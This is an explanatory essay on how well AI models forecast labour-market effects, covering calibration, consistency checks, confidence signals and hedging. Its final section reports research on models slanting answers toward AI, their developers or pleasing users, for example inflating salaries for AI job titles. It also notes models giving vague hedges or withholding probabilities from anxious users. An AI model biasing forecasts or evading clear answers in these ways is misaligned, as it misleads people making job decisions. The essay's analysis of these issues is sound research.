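The best evidence on calibration in economics comes from *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026). A treatment effect is the change that a measure causes. Economists usually estimate it by comparing people randomly chosen to receive the measure with people who weren't. Vivalt gave models study plans that researchers had published before they had results, and asked the models to forecast those results. The results first appeared in 2026, after each model's training data ended. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

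The models could reason at length but had no web search or other tools. They gave a best estimate and a range that should contain the reported result 80% of the time. For five models (GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8, and Claude Fable 5), the ranges contained between 74.7% and 82.9% of the results, all statistically compatible with 80% given the small number of papers. The oldest model, GPT-5.1, was clearly overconfident, as its ranges contained only 65.3% of the results.

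Wider ranges also tended to go with larger errors, so the models' ranges partly reflected which questions were harder. Nobody could check this in Kauk's study of extinction forecasts, because the outcomes are unknown. Overall coverage doesn't measure it, since a model could reach 80% by giving every question the same range.

The best estimates were informative too. On the 862 questions recent enough for GPT-6 Astra, its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for always predicting the average effect from the other papers and 0.040 for always predicting no effect. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, which would be about half an hour if weekly working hours in some group had a standard deviation of 10 hours.

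Vivalt guarded against leakage by excluding papers whose results had appeared earlier in talks or abstracts, and by asking the models to report any result they recognised. The models reported none in the final sample, though they reported some from papers she had already excluded. The forecasts still beat the average-effect benchmark after she removed up to half the papers, starting with those the models had forecast best.

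The sample is more favourable to the models than a random selection of economic questions would be. Only about a tenth of the 14,103 questions drawn from the research plans had a usable, closely matching result. The studies also had unusually detailed plans, and models tended to do better when the plans were longer.

These results are encouraging for a user who wants a range and not just a single figure. But an 80% range leaves a 10% chance on each side, and checking the range doesn't test how the model spreads that chance across more and less extreme outcomes. Unemployment above 10% in 2030 is an extreme outcome, to which the economists' own forecasts imply a chance of roughly 1%. A model could have perfectly calibrated 80% ranges and still be wrong by a factor of ten about the probability of such an event.

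### Months, decades and structural breaks

Nearly all the successes above concern events within weeks or months, or experiments on a limited group of people. There are good reasons to doubt that models are equally good at forecasting how AI will affect employment over decades.

Much of the information that makes the systems accurate is unavailable for questions about the distant future. Search improves forecasts because somebody has usually published relevant news, but articles from 2026 cannot report how employers hired in 2045. Market prices help because they reflect other people's forecasts. Half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so bettors already considered them nearly settled. In the euro-area study, the model's average error grew from 0.2 percentage points for the current year to 1.0 for the long term, even though the model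 received up-to-date figures.

A bigger problem is that past data may stop being a good guide. If AI could do most work more cheaply than people, the usual relationship between economic growth and hiring might no longer hold. Economists call a lasting change like this in how an economy behaves a structural break.

A short test is unlikely to contain such a break. Suppose a break has a 5% chance of occurring in any year (an invented figure). A two-year test would then have a 90% chance of containing none, since $0.95^2 \approx 0.90$, while the chance of at least one over 25 years would be 72%. Suppose also that two forecasters are equally skilled, except that one allows for breaks and the other assumes they never happen. In most two-year tests their records would look similar, even though their forecasts for 2050 would be very different. The one that ignores breaks might even score better,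 because its ranges are narrower.

ForecastBench includes thousands of questions, but they all concern the same couple of years. If no break from past trends occurred in that time, none of the questions tested whether the systems could predict one, and adding more questions about the same period wouldn't help. Researchers need more indirect tests for questions that won't be resolved for years.

Accuracy also depends on whether the question is conditional, such as what will happen to jobs *if* AI advances fast. The Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional forecasts about a year before Astral Codex Ten reported on them, and the AI systems of the time did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

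Matching superforecasters might not be enough on this subject. Astral Codex Ten notes that AI experts have predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters have. Alexander, who worries about AI risk, asked two of the specialised systems about a treaty he supports to slow AI development. They put its chances at 1% and 2.2%, and he decided that such systems were unproven on this kind of question. He admits that this looks bad, because he rejected a forecast the first time it challenged his views. A user who dislikes a model's answer about unemployment could also dismiss it by saying that models are unproven on such questions, and existing test scores can't show whether that would be justified.

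Forecasting habits that score well in short tests can be harmful when the labor market changes abruptly. The HR manager persona, which was instructed to cap implausible spikes, had the lowest error on annual job postings and the second-lowest on quarterly ones. The prompts for two other personas included instructions to dampen extremes or to return toward equilibrium after a shock. Such instructions are sensible in most years, but if AI caused hiring to collapse, a model following them would treat the correct forecast as implausible and tone it down.

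## How can a forecast for 2030 be tested today?

Nobody can score a model's probability that US unemployment will be above 10% in December 2030 until the figure comes out in January 2031. Until then, a user can ask the model related questions and check whether its answers are consistent. The user can also compare the forecast with those of experts, or score the model on similar questions with earlier dates. These tests catch some bad forecasts, but a forecast can pass all of them and still be badly wrong.

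### Answers that can't all be right

Some pairs of answers break the rules of probability, whatever happens to the economy. The answers in this table are invented.

| Questions about US unemployment | Rule | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Above 8% in December 2030? Above 10% that month? | The higher threshold can't be more likely | 6%, 9% |
| Above 10% in any month before 2031? Before 2036? | The later deadline can't be less likely | 12%, 8% |
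| Above 10% in December 2030? At or below 10%? | The answers must add up to 100% | 15%, 95% |
| The same question in different words | The answers must match | 7%, 15% |

The deadline rule applies only to questions about whether something will happen *before* a date. A model's forecasts can be consistent even if they give high unemployment a lower probability in December 2035 than in December 2030, because unemployment could spike and then fall.

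Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, introduced consistency checks for model forecasts. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the check can't show which. The researchers put 380 questions, in 1,220 variants, to two OpenAI models.

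| Check | Serious failure | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | Sum more than 20 points from 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewordings | Answers more than 20 points apart | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise or only fall, such as sports records | Forecasts for 2025–2040 well out of order | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities | Two ways of working out the chance of both events differ by more than 4 points | 68.6% | 58.8% |

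The last check has a much stricter limit, which probably accounts for some of its high failure rates. Random variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the serious rewording failures.

### When a model's 20% should be 7.3%

Conditional questions allow a more demanding check. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a model gives rapid AI progress by 2030 a 14% chance, which was the average economist's figure in the survey by Karger and colleagues. It gives unemployment above 10% a 40% chance if progress is rapid and a 2% chance otherwise. Its overall probability should then be

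$$0.14 \times 0.40 + 0.86 \times 0.02 = 0.0732,$$

or about 7.3%. If the model answers 20% when asked directly, it contradicts itself.

Raising the 40% chance of high unemployment after rapid progress can't resolve the contradiction, because even 100% would bring the total to only 15.7%. To reach 20%, the model would have to raise the chance of rapid progress to 47%, or the chance of high unemployment without rapid progress to 17%. A user who notices the contradiction can ask the model which of these it would change.

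The contradiction also means that, whatever the right probability is, the errors in the two answers add up to at least 12.7 percentage points, so at least one of them is off by more than 6 points. Somebody betting against the model at its own odds could make a guaranteed profit of 12.7 cents. They would sell it a ticket for 20 cents that pays a dollar if unemployment passes 10%, then buy back the same payout as two tickets, one for each scenario, for a total of 7.3 cents.

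*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses this guaranteed profit to measure inconsistency. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models, in separate sessions, about 14 related events, such as a stock's next-day return falling within a certain range. The average profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.2 cents against GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. When they asked GPT-OSS-120B about a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead, the profit was 0.7–0.8 cents, so the model was less consistent about distant dates, although those prompts were also more complicated.

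The test closest to the 7.3% example is in *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026). Seven recent models read short records, such as an inspection log for a faulty machine. In separate calls, they gave the probability of an event, of each possible explanation, and of the event under each explanation. Potash then measured the gap in log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, between the event probability the models gave directly and the one implied by their other answers.

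The average gap was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, both less than 2 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest average gap, at 0.37. The gap between 20% and 7.3% is 1.15, which would be a large contradiction even for Haiku. But these were puzzles with exact answers, and models may be less consistent on questions about the economy.

The 7.3% came from more careful steps, but it may not be the better answer. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the implied answer was closer to the truth in 64% of the cases with large gaps. For Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro, however, the implied answers had larger errors than the direct ones. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) found that breaking real forecasting questions into parts improved the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. Smaller steps therefore seem to help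 a little on average, but a user can't rely on them in a particular case.

### Does consistency predict accuracy?

Andrews and Sarkar found that more consistent models were more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 across the 15 models. However, the differences in accuracy were small, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. Some models' training data may also have included the outcomes.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) shows that how closely forecasters' consistency tracks their accuracy depends on the check. The paper applies ten checks to forecasters built on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using questions from forecasting sites and others generated from news articles. A positive correlation in the table means that forecasters with more inconsistent answers also had worse Brier scores.

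| Check | Forecasting sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of P, times chance of Q given P, equals chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewordings | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| One event implies another (covers thresholds and deadlines) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Overall probability matches the conditional ones (the 7.3% example) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

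The check in the 7.3% example was among the worst guides to accuracy. When inconsistency was measured a second way, the check's correlation rose to 0.77 on questions from forecasting sites but was still only 0.06 on news questions. Paleka and colleagues tested few forecasters, so these figures are uncertain. Consistency and accuracy are also related partly because more capable models tend to do better at everything.

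These correlations compare forecasters, so they could help a user choose between models, but they don't show whether a particular forecast is right. Potash's results come closer to showing this because they compare answers from the same model. In all seven models, answers with larger gaps tended to have larger errors, with rank correlations of 0.40–0.62. Part of this correlation is automatic, since a large gap means at least one answer must be far from the truth.

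A small gap is less informative. Even when a model's direct and implied answers nearly agreed, the direct answer was off by 0.21–0.41 log-odds on average, depending on the model, or about 5–10 percentage points for a probability near 50%.

A forecaster can also be consistent but implausible. Suppose a model gives rapid progress a 90% chance, and gives unemployment above 10% a 90% chance with rapid progress and a 10% chance without it. If it also answers 82% when asked directly for the overall chance of unemployment above 10%, it passes the check, though its forecast is far above anything the surveys support. A model that answers 50% to every question also passes several of the checks.

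Making a model more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked GPT-4o-mini related questions and adjusted its answers to fit together better. The forecaster became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but its accuracy and its consistency on other checks didn't reliably improve. Fluri and colleagues found that improving one kind of consistency can worsen another. When they prompted GPT-4 to consider the opposite question, its rate of serious inconsistency between opposite questions fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its rate for reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

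### Rewording and irrelevant remarks

A model's answer may change with the wording because of random noise or a lasting contradiction. Potash separated the two by asking some questions in three wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26 log-odds. GLM's gap mostly varied around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would help. Gemini's contradictions more often persisted in every wording, and averaging doesn't remove those.

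People who ask about their jobs often mention their feelings or circumstances, which can make a model's forecasts less consistent. Andrews and Sarkar added one-line notes to prompts for GPT-OSS-120B. Most of the notes increased inconsistency, including "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and one saying that the user was scared. A note in which the user guessed 70% but admitted knowing little about forecasting was among those that increased it most. A user testing a forecast about unemployment could ask once with their personal details and once without.

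Stable answers can still contradict one another. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time, so most of its contradictions were stable too. The contradictions nearly vanished when Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 events in one prompt, presumably because the model could make its answers agree. A user is therefore more likely to find contradictions by asking each question in a new conversation.

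### People contradict themselves too

Karger and colleagues checked their human forecasters in a similar way. One of the survey's three AI scenarios has to happen, so a respondent's overall forecast must lie between the lowest and highest of their forecasts for the three scenarios. The researchers invited experts, but not members of the public, to revise inconsistent or surprising answers, then dropped the forecasts that still broke this rule.

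The sample sizes before and after show how many people failed the check for 2030, 2050 or both:

| | Economic growth | Labour force participation |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 7% | 13% |
| AI experts | 10% | 10% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 11% |
| Public | 35% | 44% |

The experts' rates would have been higher without the chance to revise. The check is also lenient. The 20% in the earlier example would pass because it lies between 2% and 40%. The researchers also compared overall forecasts with the weighted average of the scenario forecasts, but they flagged only differences of more than five times the overall forecast. Somebody whose overall forecast was 5% unemployment could have given scenario forecasts with a weighted average of 29% without being flagged.

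These rates aren't comparable with the models' failure rates, because the questions and limits were different. But they show that a contradiction doesn't prove that a model is worse than an expert. The revisions and exclusions had little effect on the group medians. For example, the superforecasters' median for participation in 2050 fell from 59% to 58.2%.

### Why agreement with experts proves little

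A model that forecasts 5% unemployment in 2030 agrees with the median economist, but it may have reached that figure by reasoning or repeated it from a published survey. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with real forecasting skill would match the economists 80% of the time, and one that repeats published surveys would match them 95% of the time. A user who thought the two kinds of model equally likely should, after seeing a match, slightly lower the probability of real skill, from 50% to 46%.

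The experts could also be wrong, since nobody can score their forecasts for 2030 yet either. They don't all agree, so a model can't match every reasonable source. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median respondent in each of the five groups expects economic growth of 2.5% a year, while the typical medium-run forecast from government agencies and private forecasters is 2.0%.

A model's disagreement with the economists' survey can be more useful than its agreement. If a model knows the survey and still puts a 40% chance on unemployment above 10% in 2030, the user can ask what the economists have missed and check the reasons. Agreement would be better evidence if the model had answered before the survey was published and without web search. Researchers could arrange this by questioning models while economists are still answering a survey.

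### Scoring the earlier questions in a series

Some forecasts for 2030 come with forecasts for earlier dates. Metaculus forecasters expect unemployment among new graduates to be 7.9% in 2027 and 10.3% in 2030. They expect the number of software developers to be 1.1% below its 2025 level in 2027 and 6.6% below it in 2030. A researcher could ask a model the same questions now and score its 2027 answers once the figures are out. Karger and colleagues similarly asked their respondents to forecast the unemployment rate in March 2026 and to give a range.

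Researchers can also test models on past questions. *Hindcast* (2026) has models forecast prediction-market questions that have since settled, using only an archive from an earlier date. Questions that settled before the end of a model's training data still have to be excluded, because the model may have seen the outcomes (look-ahead leakage). A new model can therefore be tested only on questions that took a few months to settle, not five years.

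A good score for 2027 may be only weak evidence that a model's 2030 forecast is accurate. Two models that both forecast 7.9% graduate unemployment for 2027 will get the same score, even if one forecasts 10.3% for 2030 and the other forecasts no further rise.

The three probabilities behind the 7.3% can also be tested at different times. We will get evidence about the 14% chance of rapid progress before 2030, as AI systems reach or miss the abilities described in the rapid scenario. If progress isn't rapid, the 2% chance of mass unemployment in that case can be tested in 2030, but one year without mass unemployment would hardly distinguish 2% from 10%. The 40% chance of mass unemployment under rapid progress can be tested only if rapid progress happens.

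## Do a model's words match its confidence?

The tests so far accept a model's stated probability without checking whether it matches the model's confidence. But a model may give 7% on one run and 12% on the next, or use "unlikely" for both 3% and 30%. Researchers therefore compare a model's stated confidence with the probabilities it assigns to the words it generates, and with how much its answers vary when they repeat a question.

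### Three signals of confidence

| Signal | How researchers measure it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Read off the probability the model gives to each possible next token, such as "Yes" or "No" | Access to the probabilities; one run |
| Agreement between runs | Ask the same question many times and count how many answers agree | Only the answers; many runs |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model how confident it is, in words or as a number | Only the answer; one run |

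The access and costs in the table follow *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026).

A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is a product:

$$P(\text{answer}) = \prod_t P(\text{token}_t \mid \text{question and earlier tokens})$$

A token's probability is easy to misread when the answer is a forecast. Suppose a model writes "I put the chance at 7%" and assigns the token "7" a probability of 0.9. The model was 90% likely to write "7" there, but that doesn't measure whether 7% is a good forecast. The probability of "Yes" as the answer to a yes-or-no question is closer to a credence.

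Agreement between runs is also a better measure of confidence for facts than for forecasts. If a model names the same birth year in 19 of 20 runs, it is probably surer of that year than if it names five different ones. But when asked whether US unemployment will pass 10% before 2031, a model with a credence of 4% and one with a credence of 40% should both answer "no" every time. For forecasts, it makes more sense to ask for a probability in each run and see how much the numbers vary. Even then, the numbers can agree closely and still be wrong, as GPT-4o's long-term forecasts of euro-area unemployment were.

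Chat users normally see only a model's stated confidence and hedges. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated statements, or the reverse, so a good result for one signal doesn't guarantee a good result for another.

### How far the signals diverge

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models trivia and mathematics questions, and had them express confidence in three ways:

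- as a whole number from 0 to 100
- as one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea"
- by choosing to answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass

The rank correlations between the three measures were low, ranging from −0.07 to 0.25. The models stated a confidence of 90 or more in 87% of cases. Under the points system, a model with probability $p$ of being right earns an average of $p - 2(1-p)$ points by answering, which is positive when $p$ is above two-thirds. A model that is at least 90% confident should therefore never pass, but these models passed on 27% of the questions where they had stated that much confidence.

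Ghosh and colleagues also compared the labels with agreement across ten sampled answers. On the 842 questions with both signals, the labels had a smaller calibration error (0.033, compared with 0.068 for agreement), but half the resolution and a worse Brier score (0.171, compared with 0.147). The models were right on 28% of these questions, so stating 28% every time would have scored 0.202. The labels looked well calibrated mainly because, after recalibration, they stayed close to that base rate. Larger models may do better, but their labels could also have a low calibration error while distinguishing poorly between right and wrong answers.

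Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that a model's stated confidence was a better predictor of whether it would later stand by its answer or withhold it than of whether the answer was right. Token probabilities did not show this pattern. If the same holds for forecasts, "I'm 90% confident" may be a better guide to whether the model will stick to its unemployment forecast than to whether the forecast is right.

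According to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a model might take its stated confidence directly from its token probabilities or compute it separately. Research summarised in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) suggests that the computation is at least partly separate, because a model's internal states explain variation in stated confidence that token probabilities don't.

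No single signal of a model's confidence is always the best. In earlier studies, Tian and colleagues found stated confidence better calibrated than sampled probabilities, Ni and colleagues preferred token probabilities for less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues preferred agreement between answers. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that the best signal can change depending on how the signals are compared, even when the answers are identical.

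### Fifteen models vote on 885 economic claims

*Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) is the most relevant study of stated confidence in economics. It uses votes by the Clark Center's panels of leading academic economists on claims about the economy. The data cover 45,983 responses by 179 economists to 885 claims from November 2011 to January 2026. Trade, finance and public economics are the largest subjects, and 56 claims concern labour and demography.

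The researchers tested three models each from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, from older ones such as Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model was told to answer as an "expert academic economist". It chose one of five votes from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", gave its reasons in one or two sentences and rated its confidence from 1 to 10. The researchers used a single prompt with random variation turned off, so the study can't show how much the answers would change with the prompt's wording or between runs.

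In this study, a model's answer counts as accurate if it matches the economists' most common vote. Most of the claims have no settled outcome, so a correct answer could be marked wrong if that vote is wrong.

| | Average stated confidence | Match with most common vote | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 67.4% | 63.6% | 0.238 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.9% | 58.9% | 0.247 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84.8% | 64.6% | 0.270 |
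| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.4% | 61.2% | 0.277 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 79.8% | 56.8% | 0.300 |
| Grok 4.1 | 84.1% | 45.2% | 0.396 |
| Economists | 57.8% | 52.4% | 0.321 |

If a rating of 8 out of 10 is read as a probability of 80%, as in the table, all 15 models were overconfident. Only GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better than 0.25, the score a model would get by always stating 50%.

Gürdal and Torul write that several leading models stay above 80% confidence when their accuracy is well below 50%. Only Grok 4.1 does so across the claims as a whole; the others do so within particular subjects. The researchers sorted the claims into 26 topics, and in some of the most disputed areas of finance and macroeconomics, average accuracy was below 40% while average confidence remained high.

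The models also differed in how much they lowered their confidence when economists disagreed. For each one-step increase in the standard deviation of the economists' votes, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell by 25 percentage points and Grok 4.1's fell by 7. Claude chose "uncertain" on about a third of the claims, while Grok chose it on fewer than 1%. Users could therefore get very different impressions of how settled a question is, depending on which chatbot they ask.

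A model's confidence can still be informative if it is higher when the model's answers match those of economists. On the third of claims that divided economists most, each one-point increase in Grok 4's confidence went with a match rate about 16 percentage points higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence was almost uninformative on the same claims. Claude 3 Haiku's confidence ratings were nearly all one of two values, and were no higher when it matched the economists than when it didn't.

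By one measure, 13 of the 15 models were better calibrated than the economists. That comparison is unfair to the economists, who rated their confidence in their own views, not the chance that their colleagues agreed. The most confident economists often held minority views, which counts as poor calibration under this measure. The same objection applies to the models, whose prompt didn't ask them to predict the majority vote either.

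Two models gave the same vote 69% of the time, compared with 39% for two economists. On the most disputed claims, the figures were 61% and 31%. Asking several chatbots is therefore a poor substitute for asking several economists.

### Did the models' reasoning show more conviction than their votes?

"Strongly agree" made up 13.1% of the economists' responses but only 0.1% of the models'. Gürdal and Torul wanted to know whether the models' written reasons were equally cautious. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write five sample justifications for each claim, one for each possible vote. They then used a text-comparison model to measure the similarity $s_k$ between a model's actual reasons and each sample, and converted the five similarities into probabilities:

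$$\pi_k = \frac{e^{s_k/0.01}}{\sum_{j=1}^{5} e^{s_j/0.01}}$$

By this measure, 22.3% of the models' reasoning corresponded to "strongly agree" and 13.9% to "strongly disagree". The researchers conclude that the models' reasoning expresses stronger views than their votes, and that RLHF probably suppresses the strong votes. They did not test this explanation by comparing the models with versions that had no RLHF.

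The finding is less secure than the gap between 0.1% and 22.3% suggests. The average probabilities for the five votes lie between 13.9% and 24.2%. A method that couldn't tell the five samples apart would give each about 20%, so it too would find far more "strong agreement" than in the votes. The formula also magnifies tiny differences, so a similarity of 0.81 instead of 0.80 makes a vote 2.7 times as probable. The votes inferred from the reasons matched the economists' most common vote only 29–38% of the time, compared with 45–65% for the models' actual votes. Either the models' reasons differ from their votes, or the measure is noisy. Applying the measure to reasons written by economists who voted "strongly agree" would help show which.

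### Do hedges track a model's own uncertainty?

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, call a hedge faithful if it matches the model's agreement between runs. For an answer with $n$ claims,

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\text{decisiveness}_i - \text{confidence}_i\right|.$$

Decisiveness is the probability a reader would give the claim, judging only by the wording. Confidence is the share of 20 further answers that don't contradict the claim. Suppose a model writes "Obama was born in 1961" and 8 of the 20 answers give another year. Its decisiveness is 1 and its confidence is 0.6, a gap of 0.4, so its faithfulness is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If the model added a hedge that readers take to mean 65%, its faithfulness would rise to 0.95.

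Faithfulness is different from accuracy. A model that flatly states the same wrong answer every time is perfectly faithful.

Yona and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three Gemini models on factual questions. They averaged the scores so that a model that never hedges gets about 0.5. Without special instructions, the models scored 0.52–0.57 because they didn't hedge. When told to express uncertainty, they sometimes hedged answers they gave consistently and stated inconsistent ones without hedging. The best score was 0.70.

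Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, found much the same with 16 models and ten sets of questions. Average scores were 0.36–0.54 without special instructions and 0.50–0.62 with the best of several simple instructions. More elaborate prompts, which had models reflect on their own confidence, improved faithfulness by up to 61%. However, two methods designed to match confidence to *accuracy* made hedges much less faithful.

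These studies judged hedges by what people understand them to mean. But a model could use hedges consistently in its own way, such as always saying "perhaps" when it is 80% confident, and a user could learn what each one means. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each hedge phrase, they calculated how much a model's answers agreed between runs, on average, when it used that phrase.

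The phrases meant different things in different subjects. Someone who had learned what GPT-5's phrases meant on one set of questions would misjudge its confidence by 11 percentage points on similar questions and by 26 on a different set. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more stable, with errors of 8 and 12 points, but its phrases all stood for nearly the same level of confidence.

Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order across subjects, but largely because they were more confident when they used no hedge. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation between subjects dropped from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences. A user can therefore take a hedge as some evidence of doubt, but the choice between "likely" and "possibly" is weak evidence of how much doubt there is.

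A user's tone may also affect the answer. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* cites research in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when the scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious. People who fear for their jobs may therefore be less likely to get a clear probability.

### Readers trust longer answers more

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people answers that GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o gave to multiple-choice and trivia questions, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. The participants saw only the text, while the researchers also had the token probabilities.

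In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the token probability was higher for the right one about 75–78% of the time. The participants' estimates were higher for the right one only 59–60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On the multiple-choice questions, the participants mostly trusted the models too much.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the answers. Participants gave the lowest estimates for "I am not sure", higher ones for "I am somewhat sure" and the highest for "I am sure", so they understood the hedges. But they trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare answer with a hedge. For GPT-3.5, the median length was 115 words for long explanations, 34 for short ones and 9 for bare answers. The longer explanations didn't help participants tell right answers from wrong ones.

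When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the model's hedging matched its token probability, participants were better at judging whether its answers were correct. Their own answers were no more accurate, probably because few of them knew the subjects. A chat user asking about the labour market in 2030 is in a similar position, and a page of fluent reasoning could make the forecast seem more reliable than it is.

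### A sentence that fits both 2% and 80%

Suppose a user asks whether AI will disrupt employment by 2030 and the model answers, "Significant disruption is possible, but the outcome is uncertain." Let us say that "significant disruption" means US unemployment above 10%, which the sentence itself leaves open. The answer is true for a forecaster with almost any credence:

| Credence | "Possible"? | "Uncertain"? | Squared error if it happens | Squared error if it doesn't |
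|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Yes | Yes | 0.960 | 0.0004 |
| 10% | Yes | Yes | 0.810 | 0.010 |
| 80% | Yes | Yes | 0.040 | 0.640 |

To score the sentence, someone has to decide which row it belongs to. If unemployment passes 10%, a defender of the model can cite the sentence as a warning of disruption, and if it doesn't, as a statement that disruption was only possible.

Careful forecasters write "likely" when their credence is 80% and use "possible" for something lower. Liu and Cohan's results give little reason to think that models follow any fixed convention, so a model's "possible" may not mean a lower credence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) relies on human conventions, matching hedges to numbers using a meta-analysis of what people take 35 expressions to mean on average, from "impossible" to "definite". Individual readers differ from that average.

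The difference between a 2% and an 80% chance matters to someone deciding what to do. A worker might be considering a $5,000 course that would save them $50,000 if the disruption came. The course is worth its price if the chance of disruption is above 10%. The expected saving is $1,000 at 2% and $40,000 at 80%. The model's sentence is true in both cases, so it doesn't help the worker choose.

### When a percentage claims too much

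The best argument for the vague sentence is that a precise percentage may overstate the model's knowledge. The decimal in "7.3%" would be meaningless when there is no base rate to start from and answers can vary by several points between runs. Words can also convey information that a bare number can't, such as the reason for the doubt.

But this is a reason to round the number rather than omit it. If the right probability is 7.3% and the model states 10%, its expected Brier score rises by only $(0.10 - 0.073)^2$, or 0.0007. If the model's credence is 2% but it says only "possible", a reader who takes that to mean 80% adds 0.61 by the same formula. "Roughly 5–10%, mainly because nobody knows how fast companies will adopt AI" conveys the doubt and still rules out a reading of 80%.

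A range is the better answer when the user wants a quantity, such as the unemployment rate in December 2030. An answer like "Between 3.5% and 7%, with 80% confidence" can be scored alongside other such ranges. Recent models' ranges for the results of economic experiments were about the right width.

A range around a *probability*, such as 5–15%, is harder to interpret. One outcome can't show that the range was too narrow, and the model should specify whether it reflects variation between runs, disagreement among experts or something else. The range can still help with a decision. The $5,000 course is worth taking only if the probability is above 10%, which falls inside the range, so the worker has reason to look for more information before paying. If the threshold were 40%, the worker could turn the course down without a more precise estimate.

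A conditional forecast works best when most of the uncertainty comes from one factor the user can watch or has a view on. The 7.3% in the earlier example rested on a 14% chance of rapid AI progress. A user who thinks rapid progress is as likely as not can replace the 14% with 50% and get 21%, which they couldn't do if the model had given only the 7.3%.

Conditional answers can be evasive too. "Unemployment could rise sharply if AI advances quickly" includes no probabilities and no definition of "quickly". The user would need to ask how fast counts as quick, how likely such progress is, and how likely unemployment is to rise sharply with and without it.

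## Do the answers lean toward AI, the developer or the user?

A model's probabilities can be clear and consistent with each other but still all be too high, or all too low, because they share a bias. On AI and jobs, the answers could lean toward AI because the model is itself AI, toward the developer because that company has money at stake, or toward the user because part of the training rewarded answers that people liked. Researchers have found signs of all three biases, but apparently nobody has measured any of them in forecasts of unemployment.

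### An AI job title adds 10% to predicted pay

*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, for a slant toward AI. It began with 100 prompts, each asking for five recommendations on investments, study, careers or start-ups. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, and in 61% of those about careers. When it appeared, it usually came first. This doesn't establish a bias, because nobody knows how often AI should appear, and the prompts asked for the best or most promising options "right now", which encourages fashionable answers.

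Salary estimates can be checked against recorded pay. The researchers took 2,004 US job records, half with AI-related titles, and matched the two halves by year, occupation, state, industry and wage level. The models overestimated pay by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others. In a controlled test of 495 matched pairs, each model estimated the salary for both job descriptions under both titles, so that only the title changed. The AI title raised the estimate by 10.2% on average, while the recorded salaries of the AI jobs were only 2.7% higher.

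Some of that gap may come from the benchmark. The records give the "prevailing wage", which is roughly what people in the same occupation and area earn. Employers must report it when they hire certain foreign workers. It would leave out much of any extra pay that employers offer for AI skills. The models estimated salaries, so their estimates for AI jobs could be partly right and still count as too high.

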